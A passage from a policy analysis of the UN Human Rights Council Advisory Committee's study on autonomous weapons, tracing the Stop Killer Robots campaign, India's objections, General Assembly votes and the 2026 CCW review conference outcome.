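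In paragraph 87, the firmest, the Committee says states must ensure that nobody develops or deploys an autonomous weapons system unless it operates under meaningful human control. It also says there must be clear, binding rules to secure full compliance with international law. For other high-risk technologies, such as mass surveillance tools that violate privacy, the Committee asks states only to consider "binding or other effective measures".

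The study's other recommendations are more general. Governments should adopt national rules, share their weapons reviews, have independent bodies assess the effects on human rights, and suspend the use of high-risk technologies where necessary. Companies should look for possible abuses before they sell a product, and accept outside verification. Countries with more expertise should help those with less.

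| Issue | Stop Killer Robots | Advisory Committee | Australian Human Rights Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons without meaningful human control | Ban | No development or deployment | Ban if they operate free of human oversight |
| Weapons that target people | Ban, even under human control | No separate recommendation | No separate ban |
| Other autonomous weapons | Treaty rules to keep control in practice | Clear and binding rules | Regulation, and a ban where they are incompatible with human rights law |
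| Where to act | A forum open to all states, without a veto | Human rights law in existing weapons talks | A new special rapporteur, with no forum named for negotiations |
| Police and border guards | Inside the treaty | Inside the definition of "military domain" | Not discussed |

The Committee and the campaign differ most over weapons that target people. The Committee shares much of the campaign's reasoning, warning that using algorithms to classify and target people reduces human life to data and makes arbitrary force more likely. This is very close to what the campaign calls digital dehumanisation. But the Committee does not conclude that states should ban these weapons as a group.

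For instance, an officer might supervise a border gun for one hour from a nearby post, with a clear view of the strip and a switch to stop the gun. Under paragraph 87, a government could argue that this was meaningful human control, but the campaign's treaty would forbid the gun because its software selects people as targets. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that most supporters of a treaty want to ban both weapons without such control and weapons that target people. The Committee therefore stopped short of a position that is common among treaty supporters, not just the campaign's own.

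Paragraph 87 also does not define its main term, meaningful human control. The Committee had just described the expert group's failure to agree on it. The paragraph does not say whether the binding rules should be a treaty or national laws. Elsewhere the study refers to the UN Secretary-General's appeal for a treaty by 2026, but the recommendations do not repeat it or advise states to move the talks out of the CCW.

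The Committee did not take up the Australian Human Rights Commission's proposal for a special rapporteur on new military technologies. The Commission had argued that existing rapporteurs can deal with autonomous weapons only in passing, and that a specialist could investigate their use and report publicly. The NHRI Digital Rights Alliance, a network of national human rights institutions from 24 countries, also made a submission, and the text in the Asia Pacific Forum's library asks for the same post. The Commission had helped lead the drafting of that submission, so the two requests were not fully independent.

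The network had more success in arguing that national human rights institutions should have an important role in checking these technologies against the law. The Committee says the same, crediting the network's submission, and recommends that these institutions lead the assessments. A government could arrange this without waiting for the Council, though an institution would need access to military secrets to do it well.

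### What legal force the study has

The study is not legally binding. The Advisory Committee gives the Council research-based advice, so the word "must" in paragraph 87 does not create an obligation. The Committee says no specific international rules yet ensure meaningful human control, so paragraph 87 proposes new law. Other passages restate law that already binds states, such as the right to life, and a government that ignored that law would be breaking the underlying treaty.

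A judge could cite the study as expert opinion, but would probably give more weight to the Human Rights Committee's interpretations of the Covenant. The Council could have given the recommendations political weight by endorsing them. UN Geneva (2025) reported that in October 2025 the Council adopted a statement on the Advisory Committee's work, which took note of the reports on two Advisory Committee sessions and of two new research proposals. Taking note is not endorsement, and the session reports describe how the experts made the study but do not include their recommendations.

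## What has the campaign said in Geneva, how have states answered, and what has changed?

In June 2014, a year after Heyns first raised autonomous weapons at the Human Rights Council, the campaign held a briefing during the Council's summer session. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a co-founder of the campaign, hosted it for the coalition, and WILPF's Beatrice Fihn chaired the panel. The CCW had held its first meeting on these weapons a month earlier, and the organisers wanted to explain why the issue also belonged on the human rights agenda.

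### The briefing of 2014

Heyns, who was on the panel, wanted governments to consider every situation in which a machine might decide to use force, from lethal weapons in war to police robots armed with tear gas or electric shocks. According to WILPF's *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014), he saw three gaps in the law of war that human rights law could fill. In combat, human rights law protects everyone's dignity, including soldiers'. In policing, the right to security covers weapons that are not meant to kill. Human rights law also applies to operations that fall short of armed conflict, such as some counter-terrorism raids.

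Richard Moyes of Article 36 spoke about meaningful human control, which had just emerged as a key idea at the CCW. He argued that someone who presses a button in a dark room because a machine's data indicates they should is not really in control of the attack. Many delegations at the CCW had called the idea useful and others had wanted more study, but none had openly rejected it, according to WILPF's *Killer Robots Make Their Way to the Human Rights Council* (2014). Although the ICRC's own field is the law of war, its speaker, Kathleen Lawand, told the briefing that the Council had a responsibility to respond to future as well as present threats to human rights.

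WILPF also described a possible division of work in which the Council would judge whether the weapons were compatible with human rights and, if they were not, other forums would have to ban them. This overstated the Council's power, since a finding against the weapons would put pressure on disarmament diplomats to act but would not oblige them to.

Heyns presented a new report to the Council that month, and 32 states spoke in the debate, but WILPF counted only nine speakers who mentioned autonomous weapons. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted to keep the issue in disarmament forums such as the CCW. Brazil, Pakistan and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation wanted the Council to stay involved. China and Russia expressed interest but did not say where the discussion should take place.

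The campaign supported work in both forums. While urging the Council to act, WILPF also asked governments to set up a formal CCW expert group that could lead to negotiations on a protocol. Several delegations, including Croatia, Egypt, Mexico and South Africa, had already raised human rights law at the CCW's first meeting. Eleven years later, though, the Advisory Committee found human rights largely absent from the expert group's discussions.

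### India's objection

The Council adopted resolution 51/22 without a vote, but India raised concerns during that session and repeated them to the Advisory Committee while it was writing its study. The Indian diplomat Kshitij Tyagi made the fullest objection on 20 February 2024, in *Statement by India at the 31st session* (Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, 2024).

Tyagi said that humanitarian law applies in the military domain and human rights law does not, because humanitarian law already balances humanitarian concerns against military necessity. India therefore considered the subject outside the Council's mandate and said it belonged in the CCW, where experts were already working on it. India argued that a second discussion would duplicate their work and could damage it. Tyagi also thought the topic was too broad and warned against stigmatising technologies that have beneficial uses.

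Ten months later his colleague Anupama Singh made much the same case in *Statement by India at the 32nd session* (Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, 2024). She asked the Committee not to pre-empt the outcome of the specialist talks.

The legal claim is the weakest part of India's argument, because the International Court of Justice has held that the right to life continues to apply in war. India could more easily defend the narrower claim that humanitarian law settles most questions about killing on the battlefield. Its argument also does not cover policing, or a gun tower on a peaceful border.

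If the CCW's experts rarely discussed human rights, the Council's experts could have studied that subject without duplicating much of the CCW's work. They would have duplicated it if they had spent three years trying to define an autonomous weapon. Brazil had given a simpler reply to the concern about duplication in 2014, when it told the CCW meeting that the talks there should not stop bodies like the Human Rights Council from acting within their own mandates.

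India's practical argument is better. CCW meetings include military specialists and the main military powers, and armies are more likely to follow a rule that their own governments helped to write. But keeping the subject there also lets a government veto the result, an advantage that neither Indian diplomat mentioned.

### Van Rooijen at the UN in New York

Van Rooijen presented the human rights case to UN delegates in New York on 12 May 2025, at informal consultations that the General Assembly had called for. Her task was to summarise 29 submissions to the Secretary-General from regional organisations, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and companies (Van Rooijen, 2025, *Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SG's report*).

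She reported that civil society groups saw autonomous weapons as a threat to the rights to life, security and peaceful assembly, and to the ban on torture. They thought using these weapons in law enforcement would be as dehumanising as using them in war. Regional organisations feared that poorer countries would suffer most, because they lack the means to develop or regulate the weapons and might divert money from health and education to an arms race. Some companies worried that respecting rights would bring no commercial benefit unless regulation was clear and enforceable.

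Amnesty International argues that a treaty could protect people from police use of autonomous weapons without a separate chapter on policing. An army may use these weapons against missiles or tanks, but police use force almost entirely against people, so a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would more or less automatically keep them out of policing. The ban would protect people from police only if the treaty applied in peacetime, which a CCW protocol would not, so the choice of forum matters even for a rule that both forums might accept.

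At the end of the speech, Van Rooijen listed principles that she said all these groups shared, including meaningful human control, respect for both humanitarian and human rights law, and a new treaty. The need for a treaty was probably more the campaign's conclusion than a shared one. She said herself that industry's views varied, and the companies she described as supportive wanted clearer international standards, which need not mean a treaty.

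### The Council's response

Four months later, the Advisory Committee's study reached the Council. It was one of 95 reports the Council considered between 8 September and 8 October 2025, according to Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 60th session of the Human Rights Council*. Delegations discussed the study with the Committee on 25 September.

India's representative, Mohammed Hussain K.S., took note of the experts' study, which made the case for human rights law, but still maintained that humanitarian law governs the military use of these technologies and that the CCW was the right place to discuss human control. *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5* (Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, 2025) omits the earlier complaints about duplication and stigma, as well as Tyagi's claim that the subject was outside the Council's mandate. This slight change may only mean that there was no longer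 any point in trying to influence a finished study.

A majority of the Council could have endorsed the study's recommendations, and no single state could have prevented it. Universal Rights Group recorded that the Council adopted 37 texts at that session, seven of them after a recorded vote, and rejected none. The Council's October statement on the Committee's work did not endorse the recommendations.

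On 15 June 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Council that the UN had warned about lethal autonomous weapons for years and that they had now become a reality. He said states must change their laws "to require human control and ensure accountability", according to *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*, an AFP report on the website Space War.

Much of Türk's evidence concerned drones in general. His office had documented more than 1,000 civilian deaths from drone strikes in Sudan between January and May 2026, and he also spoke of mass casualties in Ukraine. Soldiers steer many military drones remotely, and AFP did not say how many of the drones had selected their own targets. In November of that year, ABC News reported that, according to activists, autonomous drones have struck targets in a few conflicts but are not yet in wide use. The deaths in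 Sudan are therefore strong evidence that drones harm civilians, but they give little indication of whether autonomy adds to that harm.

Türk's demand for human control and accountability was close to the campaign's, and his office gave it more weight than a coalition of activists could. But the passages AFP quoted were all about war, though Heyns had warned the same Council about police robots 13 years earlier.

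### Votes in the General Assembly

In New York, most governments have voted each year for UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. The Assembly passed its second, resolution 79/62, on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). That resolution created the consultations at which van Rooijen spoke.

The third resolution began in the First Committee, where all UN members consider disarmament questions before the full Assembly votes. The committee adopted it on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

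By the end of October 2026 the campaign was reporting another vote under the headline *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. This was presumably the First Committee vote, since the full Assembly usually votes in December. If so, support in the committee rose by seven states in a year. In the full Assembly, support fell by two states, to 164, between 2024 and 2025, so the overall level has hardly changed.

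The high numbers are partly due to how little the resolutions require. In 2025 states did not renew the consultations, which 96 countries had attended, and only encouraged unspecified "further exchanges". They asked the CCW's parties to finish their work "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots called it "extremely disappointing" that the text did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiating. The end of the consultations was a practical loss for the human rights argument, because they were open to all states and did not have the CCW's limited scope.

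The Assembly also stressed "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force". This resembles the Council's 2022 phrase, "the imperative of a human remaining central", but is weaker, because a person can have an important role without being central. The list of sponsors shows a clearer connection. Austria, Costa Rica and Ecuador sponsored both the Council's resolution and the Assembly's in 2025, and Austria and Panama, another of the Council sponsors, later joined a proposal for treaty negotiations in the CCW. A small group of governments has taken the subject from one forum to another, though several of them might have done so without the Council's study.

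### The expert group's text

In November 2023, states gave the CCW's expert group a mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (Human Rights Watch, 2024). In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's working draft, known as the rolling text.

The group's last session under that mandate began on 31 August 2026. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that opposition from the two countries put agreement in doubt on 4 September, the scheduled final day. The next day, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons systems. In *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026), AFP described this as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

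A shared definition is worth having, since the Advisory Committee had named the lack of one as an obstacle to regulation. Supporters of a treaty were less impressed with the rest. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for new law on these weapons, described the September report as heavily watered down.

### The review conference of November 2026

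At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November in Geneva, the parties then had to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations. Halfway through the week, the campaign published a count headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that about a dozen states wanted to do so within a year.

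Most of the bargaining took place behind closed doors, so the details depend on Løvold's account, which is openly partisan but precise. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", which would have put the experts back where they were in 2023. On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone seemed to understand.

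At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 a.m., states had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the reference. They agreed to elaborate "an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding.

An Associated Press report carried by ABC News confirms that talks will continue for two more years, until 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half full or half empty. The optimistic reading has some basis, since the experts' previous task was to draft elements of an instrument and they are now to produce the instrument itself. But any party can still stop it from becoming a treaty, and the pro-treaty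 states gave up a good deal of wording without winning Russia's agreement to negotiate.

The negotiations do not seem to have advanced human rights law much. Friday's draft would have had states "specify" and "codify" the applicable international humanitarian law and develop further rules "where appropriate". The passages Løvold quotes name no other body of law. A protocol based on that draft would have done little about a gun tower on a peaceful border. The final text does not indicate what the instrument should contain.

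Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate". Van Rooijen said that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons technology, including AI used in targeting, and that delaying a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk". In the remark Løvold quotes, she spoke about the battlefield, the natural subject for a conference on the law of war. The ICRC (2026), van Rooijen's former employer, regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

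Fihn had chaired the campaign's briefing at the Human Rights Council in 2014. When the conference ended, she headed her own advocacy group, Lex International. She told reporters that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Her colleague Løvold concluded that governments serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to pursue a treaty outside the CCW.
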